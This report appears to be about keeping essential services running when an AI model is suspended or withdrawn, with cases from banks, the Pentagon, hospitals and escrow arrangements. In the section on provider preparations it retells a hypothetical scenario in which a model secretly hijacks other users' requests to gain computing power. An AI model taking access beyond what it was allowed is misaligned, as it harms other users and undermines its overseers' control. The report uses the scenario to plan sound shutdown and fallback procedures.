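The numbers in these examples are illustrative. The ratings for clinics and benefit offices are less certain than those for banks and defence because they are based on how such work is organised, without adoption figures.

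### Fraud checks and customer service at banks

Banks widely use AI for fraud checks. Computer Weekly's *Artificial intelligence now finance sector's 'connective tissue'* reports a survey of more than 1,500 senior executives at large finance firms, in which 71% were running or piloting AI for risk management and fraud detection and 69% for customer service. The survey comes from Finastra, which sells software to banks, and "running or piloting" combines experiments with systems that customers already rely on. It also covers AI in general, so some of these systems may be specialised models that a bank trained on its own payment records, which would not be affected if a general-purpose model were withdrawn.

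Shelby describes a bank that replaces its fixed rules for monitoring payments with a learned model and then scraps the rules. If the model disappears, the bank must either let payments through unchecked or hold them, and either choice harms customers within hours. Keeping the old rules would help, although they might be much cruder. Suppose a bank makes a million payments a day, of which the model flags 0.2% for review and the old rules flag 2%. The bank's 40 reviewers can each check 50 payments a day, which is just enough to cover the 2,000 the model flags. The old rules would flag 20,000, leaving 18,000 a day unreviewed. The bank would have to release most of those and accept more fraud, or hold them and leave customers unable to pay.

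Customer service can usually wait longer. Shelby rates an AI assistant that answers routine questions as degradable, as long as the bank keeps a contact centre that can handle the calls. Questions about a branch's opening hours can wait a day, but reports of stolen cards need a response sooner.

General-purpose models rarely make the final decision at a bank. In the latest Bank of England and FCA survey of UK finance firms, 80% had deployed AI agents but only 2% had given any of them broad autonomy (Lewis Silkin, *Key Lessons From The Bank Of England And FCA's 2026 Survey*, 2026). Even counting planned deployments, fewer than 10% expected agents to approve customer outcomes, execute trades or initiate payments. At most of these firms, losing a general-purpose model would slow staff but not stop payments.

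### How long the Pentagon took to leave Claude

The best evidence of how long a large public body needs to stop using a model comes from the US Department of Defense, which the administration also calls the Department of War. In a dispute over contract terms, Anthropic refused to let the department use Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons, and the department insisted on being able to use it for any lawful purpose.

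Harris and Cho confirm in *US Federal Government And Anthropic* that on 27 February 2026 President Trump directed federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology. Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth announced the same day that he would have the company designated a supply chain risk. According to National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban*, he made a formal determination on 3 March, and the department's chief information officer then ordered all Anthropic products removed from its systems within 180 days. The order also barred contractors from using the products in their work for the department.

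The department missed the late-August deadline. Tech Times' *The Pentagon Is Racing to Replace Anthropic's Claude* (2026) reported that in early June, more than three months after the announcement, the department was still testing models from OpenAI, Google and xAI for its classified systems. On 10 September its technology chief, Emil Michael, told reporters that about 90% of the move was complete, including all the work on the Maven Smart System, the department's main platform for organising intelligence. Vincent's *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (2026) quotes him as saying that Maven had moved "months ago".

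On 5 October the department said that it had stopped using Anthropic's products, 220 days after Hegseth's announcement and more than five weeks late. MyJoyOnline's *Pentagon stops using Anthropic AI tools after blacklisting company, BBC told* reports that, according to people familiar with the matter, Claude had still been in use the week before for intelligence gathering and for military operations against Iran. They regarded it as a critical tool for sorting through vast amounts of information. Their account seems to conflict with Michael's, but Claude could have been removed from Maven and remained in other systems, since he had said that a tenth of the work was still to move.

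When EU bank authorities assess deposits and lending, they put a substitution time of more than six months in the worst category. But the 220 days reflect more than technical difficulty. Claude kept working throughout, so nobody had to accept a poor replacement. The department was also fighting Anthropic in court, and some officials may have hoped for a settlement. One former senior official told the BBC that there had been concern about moving from Anthropic to OpenAI and other tools. A department that had lost Claude overnight would probably have moved faster, but its analysts would have worked without it in the meantime.

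Lauren Kahn, a researcher at Georgetown University and a former defence official, took the delay as a sign that these systems are "not just plug and play". The department's contracts support her view. In July 2025 it signed contracts worth up to $200 million each with four AI companies, including Anthropic, but the following year it still needed months to put other suppliers' models into classified use. A second supplier under contract can replace the first only once its model is approved to run where the work happens.

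Michael now says that relying on a single model was a mistake regardless of the dispute's merits, because any supplier might fall behind its competitors. He also says that Maven's users like the newer versions of ChatGPT much better than Claude and find xAI's Grok much faster. He has an interest in calling the change a success, but if he is right, the delay had little to do with the quality of the replacements.

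The case is weaker evidence about civilian agencies. MeriTalk's *DOD Halts Use of Anthropic AI* reports that a federal judge in California ruled for Anthropic on 27 August in its challenge to the broader federal restrictions. An appeals court in Washington upheld the Pentagon's exclusion on 25 September but did not bar the company's products from the rest of the government, according to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). The 220 days therefore apply to the exit of a military department with unusually strict security rules, and a benefits office might need less time.

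### Software maintenance and cyber defence

When a coding assistant is withdrawn, the software it helped to write keeps running. Harm begins when that software needs repair, which may be weeks later for a stable program or the same afternoon for one with a serious fault. In the UK survey, operations and IT account for about 31% of the AI systems finance firms reported, but this share does not measure how many programmers could work without them. Coding assistance is also among the jobs that firms are willing to give to agents.

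When a model used for coding is withdrawn, another can often take over quickly, since many code editors offer several. Programmers can also do the work themselves if they understand the code. But suppose a model wrote most of a payment program and the engineers who approved it have since left. Their successors would have to work out what the program does before they could safely change it, and that could take longer than the change itself. Software maintenance would then be a critical use because payments depend on the program, but only at firms where no one understands the code.

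Cyber defence is a more awkward case because the models best at finding software flaws are also the ones a government is most likely to suspend. UK authorities warned in May 2026 that the cyber abilities of the most advanced models already exceed those of a skilled practitioner, at greater speed and scale and lower cost. RegTech Analyst's *Bank, FCA and Treasury set out AI resilience rules* (2026) reports that the same statement encouraged firms to consider automated defences that could keep pace with AI attacks. A bank that follows this advice will be better protected against attackers but more exposed to an order like the one in June.

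The harm from losing a defensive model depends on what the model is used for. If it monitors a network for intruders, an attack could be missed within hours of the loss. If it searches old programs for flaws, the search can usually pause for a few weeks, unless attackers are using a similar model on the same programs. Weaker models can do part of the work, as the June comparison of models on Amazon's technique showed, and security specialists can do some of it more slowly. The NSA's loss of Mythos 5 in June shows that a suspension can affect a defender whose work matters to a whole country.

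### Emotional support

A companion chatbot's function is the conversation itself, and users notice its loss at once. Do and colleagues found signs of distress in users' posts after such losses. Another model may not help someone attached to a particular one, but it may satisfy a person who mainly wants company in the evening.

This service does not count as critical under the bank test, because the harm falls on individual users and does not threaten the wider economy. The UK's impact tolerances would suit it better, since a few users could suffer intolerable harm within days. Counting a chatbot's users would also overlook them.

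### Evidence and judgement side by side

In this table, only the second column reports evidence. The other columns are judgements about a sudden withdrawal with no notice.

| Use | Evidence of adoption or dependence | When harm begins | Who could step in | Critical? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clinical notes | Reasoning only | After weeks | Doctors, who would see fewer patients | Probably not |
| Sorting patients' messages | Reasoning only | Within hours | Nurses, for a few days | Yes, if no nurse is free |
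| Bank fraud checks | 71% of surveyed finance firms run or pilot AI for risk and fraud | Within hours | Older rules, if the bank kept them | Yes, at large banks |
| Bank customer service | 69% of the same firms run or pilot it | After hours or days | Contact-centre staff | Usually not |
| Benefit decisions | Reasoning only | After days or weeks | Caseworkers, with a growing backlog | Yes, if first payments are late |
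| Military intelligence | The Pentagon took 220 days to leave Claude | Within hours during operations | Other approved models; analysts | Yes |
| Software maintenance | Operations and IT make up about 31% of reported AI systems at UK finance firms | After weeks, or at once for a serious fault | Another model; programmers who know the code | Rarely |
| Cyber defence | Parts of the NSA reportedly lost Mythos 5 in June 2026 | Within hours for monitoring | Weaker models; specialists | Yes, for vital networks |
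| Emotional support | Distress rose in users' posts after companies changed or ended companions | At once | Another chatbot for some; other people | Not by the bank test |

Bank fraud checks and military intelligence are the strongest candidates for critical uses, because they matter to many people outside the organisation and a failure would cause harm quickly. Either use would be less critical if the organisation already had a second approved model running.

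The fourth column is the least certain because it depends on the assumption that the nurses, contact-centre staff and programmers are still there and still know how to do the work.

### Accelerator or necessity

Johnny Yu, a research manager at the market research firm IDC, argues that AI is still usually an accelerator rather than a core part of how applications work. He thinks firms should restore their critical services first in an outage. He told ITPro, in *What does disaster recovery look like in an AI-centric world?*, that firms planning to depend deeply on AI currently have few ways to keep it available. If most customers waited out the overlapping outages of early September, which lasted two to three hours, that would fit his view, but only for short interruptions.

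The UK survey also supports Yu. People still make and carry out most of the decisions that agents support, and they could presumably make them without the agents' recommendations. If so, withdrawing the model would slow those decisions down.

Shelby counters that firms often cut staff when they save time. A plan for people to take over is useful only if those people still work there, remember how to do the job and practise it. Otherwise the fallback is "fictional", and a system the firm recorded as degradable is really irreducible. The firm may not notice the change, because ordinary budget decisions can cause it while the plan on file stays the same.

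In a hypothetical contact centre, 200 people once answered 10,000 calls a day, 50 each. An AI assistant now answers 70% of the calls, so the firm keeps 60 people for the other 3,000. If the assistant is withdrawn, those 60 can answer perhaps 3,900 calls a day with 30% overtime, leaving 6,100 unanswered. The firm would have to hire 140 people to return to its original staffing. At 20 hires a week, with four weeks of training for each group, the last recruits would start work after 11 weeks. The assistant was an accelerator when the firm bought it, but became a necessity once the firm no longer employed the people it had replaced.

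Speed alone can have the same effect, even if no staff are laid off. One US official told Vincent that work that took four hours on government systems took him 20 minutes at home with a paid Claude subscription. The difference reflects his tools as well as the model, since the government platform did not let him build agents or connect it to his inbox. But a team that came to rely on working twelve times faster would take on more work to match. If it lost the tool, five hours of its weekly work would take 60, and nobody would have the extra time.

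Another official has told staff to run every product through AI at least once before bringing it to him, partly so that they learn a new skill. People who use AI every day have fewer occasions to practise working without it.

Shelby's argument is conceptual and includes no measurements of how quickly people lose a skill or how many firms have let their fallbacks lapse. Job cuts are easier to observe than forgotten skills and probably matter sooner, because a firm loses all of a trained person's ability when they leave, while someone who has relied on a model for a year may only be slow at first without it. Yu's description seems right for most organisations today, and Shelby's explains how that could change without anyone deciding it should. A regulator could test which description fits a particular firm by asking it to run the service without the model for a day.

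### The UK's reliance on a few suppliers

The UK has unusually detailed figures on suppliers. The Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2026) presents the Bank's fourth survey with the FCA. Of the 196 firms that replied, 86% used AI. The previous edition (2024) gives the figures in the middle column below.

| Measure | 2024 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Firms using AI | 75% | 86% |
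| AI uses or systems supplied by third parties | About a third | 39% |
| Share of the three largest model providers | 44% | 54% |
| Share of the three largest cloud providers | 73% | 79% |

Legal 500's *AI In Financial Services* (2026) cautions that the respondents and the questions changed between surveys, and that most of the detailed 2026 results come from only 105 firms. Part of the rise may reflect which firms replied.

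Firms rely more on third parties for the systems that matter most to them, and 53% of these "high-materiality" systems come from third parties. The ten largest respondents run 62% of them, and large banks are also the most likely to have critical functions. Firms rated many of their cloud suppliers as both highly critical and hard to replace, but only a minority had tested a plan for leaving them. Only 24% relied on deep technical understanding of the AI they bought, compared with 77% for the AI they built themselves. The remaining buyers mostly depended on the supplier's assurances and the contract.

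The shares in the table are based on relationships between firms and suppliers, so they can understate how many firms would suffer if one supplier stopped. Suppose ten banks each buy from two model providers, which makes 20 relationships. If eight of the banks use the same provider, it has 40% of the relationships but serves 80% of the banks. The shares can also exaggerate the danger, because a provider behind a bank's fraud checks counts the same as one that only helps write its newsletters.

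In 2025 the Bank of England and the FCA set up an AI Consortium, whose subjects include dependence on outside model providers. At its February 2026 meeting, members discussed how little control firms have over suppliers' changes, which often come at short notice, according to EIN Presswire's *Artificial Intelligence Consortium minutes* (2026). They also noted that failures might spread between firms that use different models, for example because the systems share other dependencies. These are members' views and not official policy, according to the Bank of England's *Artificial Intelligence Consortium minutes* (2026).

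UK law lets the finance ministry designate a supplier as a critical third party if its failure would threaten the stability of the financial system or confidence in it. Parliament's Treasury Committee called on the ministry to designate the major AI and cloud companies by the end of 2026, and recommended stress tests for shocks caused by AI, according to JD Supra's *UK Treasury Committee Report Expresses Concern Over Current Approach To AI*. Insurance Journal's *Bank of England Says it Is Testing AI Risks to Financial System* reported in April 2026 that the ministry had not committed to that date.

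### Many small uses of one model

A bank that assesses each use of a model separately can miss how much it depends on the provider. In Shelby's example, one outside model supports a customer-service assistant, several office tools and a program that reads documents from new customers. Perhaps none of these is critical on its own, but the bank would lose them all at once if the model were withdrawn.

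Suppose a bank has 60 small tools that run on the same model, and each saves a team 15 hours a week. No single tool justifies a fallback, but together they save 900 hours a week, the work of 24 full-time staff. If several of the bank's larger tools have fallback plans, those plans may all rely on the same people. For example, twenty clerks could cover for the document reader or the assistant, but not both at the same time. Reviewing each plan separately would not reveal this problem, so the bank would have to add up the hours that all the plans require from each team.

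The firm's list of AI uses may be incomplete. Shelby notes that AI often comes inside a product the firm bought for another purpose, or through a team that never recorded it in the register. The firm may then learn that it depends on the AI only when the tool stops working.

UK Finance, the trade body for British banks, warns that a precautionary shutdown of a shared service could disrupt many firms at once. Each firm may have a sensible plan to move to a rival model, but the plans can all fail together because the rivals have limited computing capacity. Suppose one model handles 40 of every 100 requests from a sector, and its rivals handle the other 60 while running at 80% of their capacity. The rivals could process 75, which leaves room for only 15 of the 40 displaced requests. The other 25 would have to wait until the rivals added machines or other customers used less.

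If a provider first limited the less important uses, the fraud checks and patient messages might fit into the 15. But a rival provider can't tell from a request alone whether a hospital or a hobbyist needs the answer more urgently. A regulator may not know either, because a survey of banks doesn't show how many hospitals use the same model, or whether both sectors plan to switch to the same rival when that model is withdrawn.

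## How can essential uses continue after a model is switched off?

A rival provider can put a hospital's requests ahead of a hobbyist's only if someone has already told it which requests come from the hospital. Most other parts of a continuity plan also have to be ready before anyone finds a fault in the model, because its provider may then have only hours to act, and customers may have less time.

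Planning for continuity also makes it easier to switch a model off. Microsoft withdrew its chatbot Tay after 16 hours, and Meta withdrew its Galactica model after three days, before many products depended on either. *Deployment corrections* (O'Brien, Ee and Williams, 2023), a guide for developers who discover a danger after release, warns that companies may hesitate more once other people's work depends on their models. A provider has less reason to hesitate if it knows that hospitals can manage without its model.

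### What the provider prepares

O'Brien and colleagues suggest that developers keep records that separate safety-critical customers, such as emergency services and mental health apps, from ordinary companies and individual subscribers. Developers then know whom to contact first. Each record would need to include what service the customer provides to others, how many hours that service can be interrupted, what will replace the model and whom to call at night.

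The provider can't see all essential uses, so deployers would have to report them up the supply chain. Some would exaggerate if being listed gave them priority, so the provider could ask for evidence, such as the results of a day's work without the model. Rival providers need the same information because they will receive the diverted requests, but few companies would give a competitor their customer list. A public body could hold the information instead. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, might coordinate the switch to fallbacks in critical infrastructure.

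If 200 safety-critical customers each need a ten-minute call and 20 people are on duty, the last call ends after 100 minutes. That is longer than the 90 minutes the government reportedly gave Anthropic in June to take its models down. An automatic message can reach everyone at once, so staff can phone the customers who haven't confirmed that their fallback is running. When the danger is immediate, the provider has to stop the model first and explain afterwards, so a hospital shouldn't count on any notice.

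Customers will usually turn first to an older model from the same provider. Anthropic, for example, listed 16 active models in early December 2026. But an older model may have the same fault as the one withdrawn. In a scenario that O'Brien and colleagues invented, a model secretly takes over other users' requests to get more computing power. The developer shuts it down and won't replace it with an earlier one until it knows whether those models could do the same.

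Anthropic's defence in June shows how awkward this check can be. The company argued that the results that alarmed officials were harmless, partly because Opus 4.8 could reproduce them. If officials had still considered the results dangerous, they would have had a reason to switch off Opus 4.8 as well.

A provider can prepare for the check by recording what its models have in common, such as training data and safeguards, and keeping one available that shares less with the newest. Keeping an extra model available costs money. Anthropic's *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* (2025) says that the cost and complexity of serving models grow roughly in proportion to their number, which is why the company retires old ones. Anthropic has promised to keep the weights of every model it has released publicly. But a stored model can't replace a withdrawn one overnight, because the company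 would first have to find machines to run it and test its safeguards against newer attacks.

A provider that switches off one model frees the machines that ran it, and can probably use many of them to run an older model in its place. Rival providers receive extra requests without extra machines. *ContinuityBench* (2026), a test of moving conversations from one provider to another, ran into this problem on a small scale when it tried Google's Gemini as an additional backup during development. It ran 100 conversations at once, but the free version of Gemini accepted only 15 requests a minute. This caused a "retry storm", in which programs keep repeating refused requests and add to the load, so the final experiment left Gemini out. Paying customers get higher limits, but a hospital would still need a contract that reserves capacity for it.

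A contract for a model has to let the provider cut off service immediately, unlike a bank's contracts with its suppliers. Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service*, as quoted in ConductAtlas' *Provision record*, allow the company to suspend access if it reasonably believes its services are at risk or the law prohibits it from supplying the customer. O'Brien and colleagues recommend that any guarantee of minimum uptime exclude emergencies, because a provider breaking its guarantee is under pressure to bring a dangerous model back early. In return, the contract could require the provider to name a fallback, help customers move to it and refund any prepaid fees.

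A broad power to suspend can also harm customers who have done nothing wrong. In April 2026, Anthropic cut off a company with more than 60 accounts. The company complained that it had received no explanation and could appeal only through an online form. According to Tom's Hardware, Anthropic later restored the accounts, and the suspension was apparently caused by a false alarm. Customers therefore need a quick way to reach someone who can correct a mistake.

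The provider also needs someone on duty with the authority to act. In the scenario of the hijacked requests, the trouble starts at about 1 am, and by 5 am the security team has discovered that someone is tampering with them. The chief executive is asleep, so the team's leader shuts the model down, as a plan written in advance allows. A provider could rehearse this scenario on a test copy of its service and time how long its staff take to reach the registered customers and start the fallback model.

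### Shelby's five steps for the deployer

Shelby's AI Resilience Framework is a five-step method for organisations that use AI. It builds on the important business services and impact tolerances that UK financial firms already have to define, but a hospital could follow it too.

The organisation begins by listing every AI component behind each important service, including those inside products it has bought. Providers' records can help. Anthropic, for example, lets customers download their usage by model and by API key, the code that identifies a program to the service. These records don't show which models other companies' software uses, so the organisation also has to ask its suppliers. Gartner's *Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Suspensions Are a Sovereignty Warning Bell* (2026) recommends ranking the affected processes by how critical and autonomous they are, how easily people can reverse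 their actions, and how much they depend on a particular model.

The organisation then assigns each component to one of four tiers, based on how much the component matters to the service and whether anything could replace it.

| Tier | Importance to the service | Available fallback | What the organisation does |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | High | None | Informs the board, plans an exit and tries to create a fallback |
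| 2 | High | Another model, or a reduced service | Decides how long it can run without the AI and rehearses the switch |
| 3 | Low | None | Checks that nobody has started using it for critical work |
| 4 | Low | Another model | Monitors it in the ordinary way |

The third step extends impact tolerances to wrong answers. A bank's payment system normally either works or stops, but an AI system can keep answering on time while its answers get worse. Shelby's example is a model that scores loan applications and becomes less accurate as the bank starts lending to a new kind of customer. The system never goes down, so no alarm sounds. Shelby therefore wants firms to decide in advance how many errors count as a failure, and to look for them with a "canary set", test inputs whose right answers the firm already knows.

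Suppose a hospital puts 200 test recordings through its note-writing model every day. The model normally gets 2% wrong, so the hospital expects four errors and decides to treat ten or more as a failure. A model working normally would fail by chance about once every four months. If the error rate rose to 8%, the model would fail on about 19 days out of 20. It would probably also fail if the provider had redirected requests to a much worse model without anyone at the hospital noticing.

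In the fourth step, which Shelby calls the fallback doctrine, the organisation tests its fallbacks and treats a "fictional" fallback, one that exists only on paper, as a serious finding. If nothing can replace the AI, the organisation plans how to leave the provider and redesigns its systems to make a replacement possible.

An organization that relies on an AI model also has to decide what happens in the minutes before a fallback starts. A system "fails closed" if it stops when the AI is missing and "fails open" if it carries on without it. If the model that sorts patients' messages stops, the clinic's software could hold every message or deliver them all unsorted. Delivering them is safer if a nurse is reading them. *Preserving Decision Sovereignty in Military AI* (2026) makes the related point that stopping may be the safer choice for armed forces, but a system that can only stop is fragile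 if it has no replacement.

Finally, the organisation adds up everything it gets from each provider and assesses the provider as it would any other critical supplier.

Shelby illustrates the framework with three stylised examples and gives no results from a real firm. Shelby acknowledges that firms can't easily monitor a model they reach through an outside interface, since its version may change without notice. Canary sets still work with such models because they need only the model's answers.

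### GitLab's published plan

GitLab, which sells software for writing, testing and releasing code, has published its *AI Continuity Plan*, the procedure it follows if a supplier of AI models changes its terms to allow training on GitLab's or its customers' material. Many of the steps would be the same if a government ordered a model switched off.

GitLab's AI features reach their models through an abstraction layer. When a supplier's new terms would harm customers, GitLab considers turning off the affected features and, if it does, announces this on its status page. The team responsible for the feature and a separate group of model testers then run a small trial of an alternative model that the layer already supports. If the trial goes well, GitLab redirects requests to that model, usually without waiting for its monthly software release.

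If none of those models is good enough, GitLab has to find a new supplier, and it gives customers 30 days' notice before that company handles their data. Fable 5 was off for 18 full days in June, so a replacement from a new supplier would have arrived after the original was back. A model from an existing supplier needs no such notice, so other deployers can save weeks by finishing the contract, privacy review and any customer notice for a second supplier before they need it.

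GitLab can turn off an AI feature because its customers can write code without it, but turning it off is not a good solution for a clinic that uses AI to sort messages. GitLab's plan also requires the company to train its teams, but it doesn't describe an exercise in which the company works without a supplier.

After Fable 5 became unavailable in June, customers who didn't need that particular model could send their work to Opus 4.8, and an abstraction layer would have made the switch easier. Codekeeper, a company that stores copies of software and AI materials for its clients, argues that abstraction layers wouldn't have helped in such a case because the model was gone, but this is true only for customers who needed Fable 5 itself.

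### Comparing the fallbacks

The entries in this table are judgements about a typical deployer.

| Fallback | How soon it could start | Main weakness | What could remove it too |
|---|---|---|---|
| Older model from the same provider | Minutes, if the software already allows for it | May be worse at difficult work | The same fault, or an order that covers the whole provider |
| Rival provider's model | Minutes after approval, or months without it | Behaves differently and may be short of capacity | A fault common to the most capable models |
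| Open-weight model | Minutes if already running, weeks if not | Needs machines and people to run it | A fault that makes it unsafe to use |
| Simpler software | Minutes, if someone still maintains it | Handles only predictable work | Neglect |
| Staff | Hours, if they still work there | Slow and hard to expand | Job cuts and loss of practice |

An older model from the same provider is often the easiest fallback because the same contract and connection usually cover it, but it also relies on that provider's systems. During the outages of 3 September, Anthropic reported that all its models had recovered except the older Opus 4.8 and Opus 5, according to Republic World's *Global AI Blackout*. Customers who had moved from the newest models to either of these would have been worse off.

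A rival's model avoids that problem, but the deployer has to choose it carefully. *Meta-Benchmarks for Financial-Services LLM Evaluation* (2026) suggests scoring models on each ability a task needs and naming the best one from a different provider as the substitute. The scores use Elo points, a chess rating system in which the gap between two players' ratings predicts how often each will win. The paper treats a ten-point gap as materially worse than a two-point gap. On the standard chess scale, though, a player with a ten-point lead wins only about 51.4% of the time. If the paper's scale is similar, a hospital would learn more from testing both models on its own notes than from such a small gap. The paper says any substitute also needs separate security, legal and risk reviews.

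Moving a task that is already under way to another model is harder than starting a new one. Another provider's model has no record of the conversation, so the deployer's software has to keep the history and send it. *ContinuityBench* tested this by asking the second model about something the user had told the first. Graham Pottie, an information security manager quoted by ISMS.online (2026), also warns that tools and agents built around one model may not work on another. *Preserving Decision Sovereignty in Military AI* recommends converting every model's output to a common format and keeping rules, such as limits on authority, in the organisation's own software. A hospital's rule for flagging chest pain may not work the same way in the next model if it exists only in instructions written for the previous one.

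A deployer that runs an open-weight model on its own machines can't lose it to a supplier's decision. Kilo, a maker of coding tools, gives the example of Cursor, which had built its own model, Composer 2.5, from the open-weight Kimi K2.5 before OpenAI announced plans to cut Cursor off. Kilo also notes that the smaller of OpenAI's two gpt-oss models runs on a laptop with 16 gigabytes of memory. A clinic could therefore run an open model, although a laptop couldn't serve a large hospital and the clinic would have to check whether the model's notes were good enough.

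Simpler software can do part of a model's work. A form with boxes for symptoms, medicines and follow-up appointments records what the next doctor most needs to know, though it doesn't write the note. Gartner advises companies to pause work where lower quality is unacceptable, and to hand some of it back to people if only the most capable model was good enough. It also advises them to choose the fallback for each kind of work themselves rather than accept whatever model the provider switches them to.

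### A hospital that loses its note-writing model

Suppose a hospital uses one model to write 10,000 notes a day from recorded consultations, and the provider switches it off. The hospital has approved an older model from the same provider for routine notes, which make up 50% of the total. A rival provider has reserved enough capacity for 30%, and staff can write 15%. Together these cover 95%, leaving 500 notes a day unwritten.

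The provider then finds that the older model has the same fault and switches it off too. The rival and the staff can still write 4,500 notes a day, so coverage falls to 45% and 5,500 notes go unwritten each day. Over 18 days, the length of time Fable 5 was off, the backlog would reach 99,000 notes instead of 9,000.

Staff could not close the gap by typing more. At ten minutes a note, the 1,500 notes they already type take 250 hours a day, which is an extra hour for each of 250 doctors. Typing the 5,500 missing notes would take another 917 hours a day.

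If there were a 30% chance that the older model shared the fault, the expected coverage would be 0.7 × 95% + 0.3 × 45% = 80%. But the actual coverage would be either 95% or 45%, and a rota planned around the average would be far too small if it were 45%. The hospital therefore has to check whether it could get by on 45%.

Whether a hospital can keep up its essential notes depends on which notes it writes first. Suppose 3,000 of its daily notes are urgent because another doctor or nurse needs them within a day, for example when a patient changes wards or starts a new medicine. If the hospital can still produce 4,500 notes a day, it can write all the urgent ones and 1,500 others. If demand from other hospitals halves the capacity it gets from a rival model, the total drops to 3,000, which covers the urgent notes but leaves no margin for a doctor who is off sick. This works only if the hospital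 can identify the urgent notes without the missing model.

An open-weight model on the hospital's own machines could write 2,000 notes a day. This would change little while the older model works, because only 500 notes are missing. If the older model becomes unavailable, the open-weight model raises coverage from 45% to 65%. The hospital gains more from a small fallback that is unlikely to fail at the same time as the others than from extra capacity on the older model.

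### When the provider is bankrupt and the model is safe

If a provider goes bankrupt but its model is still safe, a hospital that uses it will want to keep it, much as a failed bank's customers keep the same payment system.

*When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) argues that a sudden liability of about $20 billion would probably bankrupt most AI start-ups, since their assets are mostly intangible. The company valuations behind that estimate are out of date, but a large enough judgment could still bankrupt a provider. The model might have to stay off if the judgment was for harm it caused, but it could still be safe to use if the provider failed because it lost a copyright case or investment collapsed.

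Someone other than the provider needs a copy of the weights. Anthropic promises to preserve its models' weights for "at minimum, the lifetime of Anthropic as a company", so customers can't rely on that promise if the company closes. Under an escrow agreement, an independent agent holds a copy and releases it only in circumstances the parties defined in advance. Codekeeper lists insolvency and the end of operations among the usual ones. The customer requests a release, and the agent informs the provider, allows time for objections, and then delivers the material.

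Codekeeper also recommends negotiating a release that applies when a provider chooses to retire or replace a model. This may be reasonable for an ordinary retirement, but after a suspension it would give customers copies of a possibly dangerous model. The agreement should therefore exclude any withdrawal on safety grounds. Each stored copy could also be stolen.

A model's weights alone would be of little use to a hospital, which would also need the software that runs the model, the filters around it, suitable machines and people who understand them. A cloud host is better placed to take over. Amazon Bedrock and one version of Google Cloud's service already set their own retirement dates for Claude models, so they have some independence over how they offer them. An agreement could allow such a host to keep serving registered customers for a fixed period after the provider fails.

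Someone has to pay for that period. If the machines for registered customers cost $2 million a month and the engineers who look after them cost another $1 million, six months would cost $18 million. EU authorities expect a bank to set aside at least six months of costs for a supplier that refuses resolution-resilient terms. While the provider is healthy, customers could pay a small charge into an account that its creditors can't reach. Six months isn't generous, since half the programmers in the study of retired models took more than about five months after the announcement to move.

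American bankruptcy law could still delay the transfer. A bankrupt company's property forms an "estate", which is used to pay its creditors. Morgan Lewis' *Bankruptcy Issues Raised by Generative AI* (2026) explains that an AI company's estate may be hard to define, because its products can depend on data, software and even model weights that belong to others. Courts have held that a company may need the owner's consent to pass on a non-exclusive licence, so a buyer might get the model without the right to use everything in it.

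Even keeping a licence can be difficult for a bankrupt provider. Some federal appeals courts, including the one that covers Delaware, don't let a bankrupt company keep a contract without the other side's consent if the law would forbid transferring it, even if the company has no plan to transfer it. Others, including the one that covers Massachusetts, require consent only if the company actually intends to transfer it. A provider might therefore be able to keep its model running if it files for bankruptcy in Boston, but need every licensor's agreement if it files in Delaware.

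The law firm Baker Donelson warns that an AI company's most valuable assets, including fine-tuned weights, may be impossible to transfer without consent or regulatory clearance. Another firm, Lowenstein Sandler, points out that a bankrupt AI company may own only the adjustments it made to another company's closed model. Its customers may be in a better position, because the underlying model is still running and they mainly need someone to take over the adjustments.

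Courts have given little guidance so far. Morgan Lewis finds almost no bankruptcy cases about AI assets, and says the best known, the 2025 failure of the company behind Builder.ai, mainly concerned alleged fraud and exaggerated claims about its AI. The Bank of England had the legal power to transfer Silicon Valley Bank's UK arm to HSBC, but an AI provider's customers would have to rely on agreements that no court has tested.

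### Plans that nobody has tried

Legal terms, like staffing plans, can fail in practice. Codekeeper says they are only as useful as what someone has deposited and tested. The company sells those services, but the point is fair. A hospital that has never sent a note to its backup provider may find, on the day its model is switched off, that its backup account has expired.

A hospital that switched off its model for a day to practise could delay patients' care, so it might start with one ward and a few extra staff. It could also regularly send a small share of its work to the fallbacks. If it sent 5% of its notes, or 500 a day, to a rival model, staff would soon notice an expired account or a format that no longer worked. If 250 doctors each wrote one note by hand every week, the weekly total would be about 42 hours.

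This small, steady flow doesn't test whether the rival could handle 3,000 notes a day while other hospitals are asking for the same. Testing that would require an exercise involving the rival and many organisations. No rehearsal can reveal whether the older model shares a fault that nobody has found yet, which is another reason to plan for the 45% case.

Many organisations already follow ISO 27001, an international information security standard with controls that require them to plan for disruption, test their plans regularly and prepare to leave cloud services. ISMS.online argues that these controls should now cover AI suppliers. But a company can list its AI provider for an audit without ever testing how its work would continue without the model, so an auditor should ask what happened the last time the company switched the model off.

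### What it costs, and who should pay

The hospital's fallbacks differ in how much they cost and when the hospital pays. If the rival charged five cents a note to reserve capacity for 3,000 notes a day, the hospital would pay $150 a day, or about $55,000 a year. Staff writing notes by hand at $100 an hour would cost $25,000 a day, but only while the model was off. Running the open-weight model might cost $120,000 a year whether or not anyone needed it.

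In the 45% case, the open-weight model's 2,000 notes would save 333 hours of writing a day, worth about $33,000. Over 18 days that is $600,000, so the model would pay for itself if such a gap happened once every five years. The estimate leaves out harm to patients, which would make the model more worthwhile, and the chance that the gap never comes, which would make it less so. A small clinic might reasonably decide that a paper form and a list of urgent cases are enough.

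Most deployers should pay for their own on-site fallbacks, because they decide how many staff to keep and how much work to give to AI. If somebody else paid, they would have less reason to keep staff who could take over. But a deployer can't find out whether two of a provider's models share a fault, or keep an older model available, so the provider should pay for both tasks and recover the cost through its prices. This would burden small providers more than large ones, and requiring it could make the market more concentrated. For a public hospital, the government pays either way.

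Compensation is harder to settle. If providers had to cover every loss that a withdrawal caused, they would choose their fallbacks carefully, but they would also have a strong reason to delay switching off a model that might be dangerous. If they owed nothing, customers would bear the losses even when a withdrawal was a mistake. O'Brien and colleagues want providers to settle refunds and other remedies before release, so that the cost doesn't deter a necessary shutdown. Providers could also pay into a common fund according to how much of their business comes from safety-critical customers. The fund would compensate those customers after a withdrawal, so what a provider paid would not depend on whether it switched off its model.

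## Should a dangerous model ever stay available to some users?

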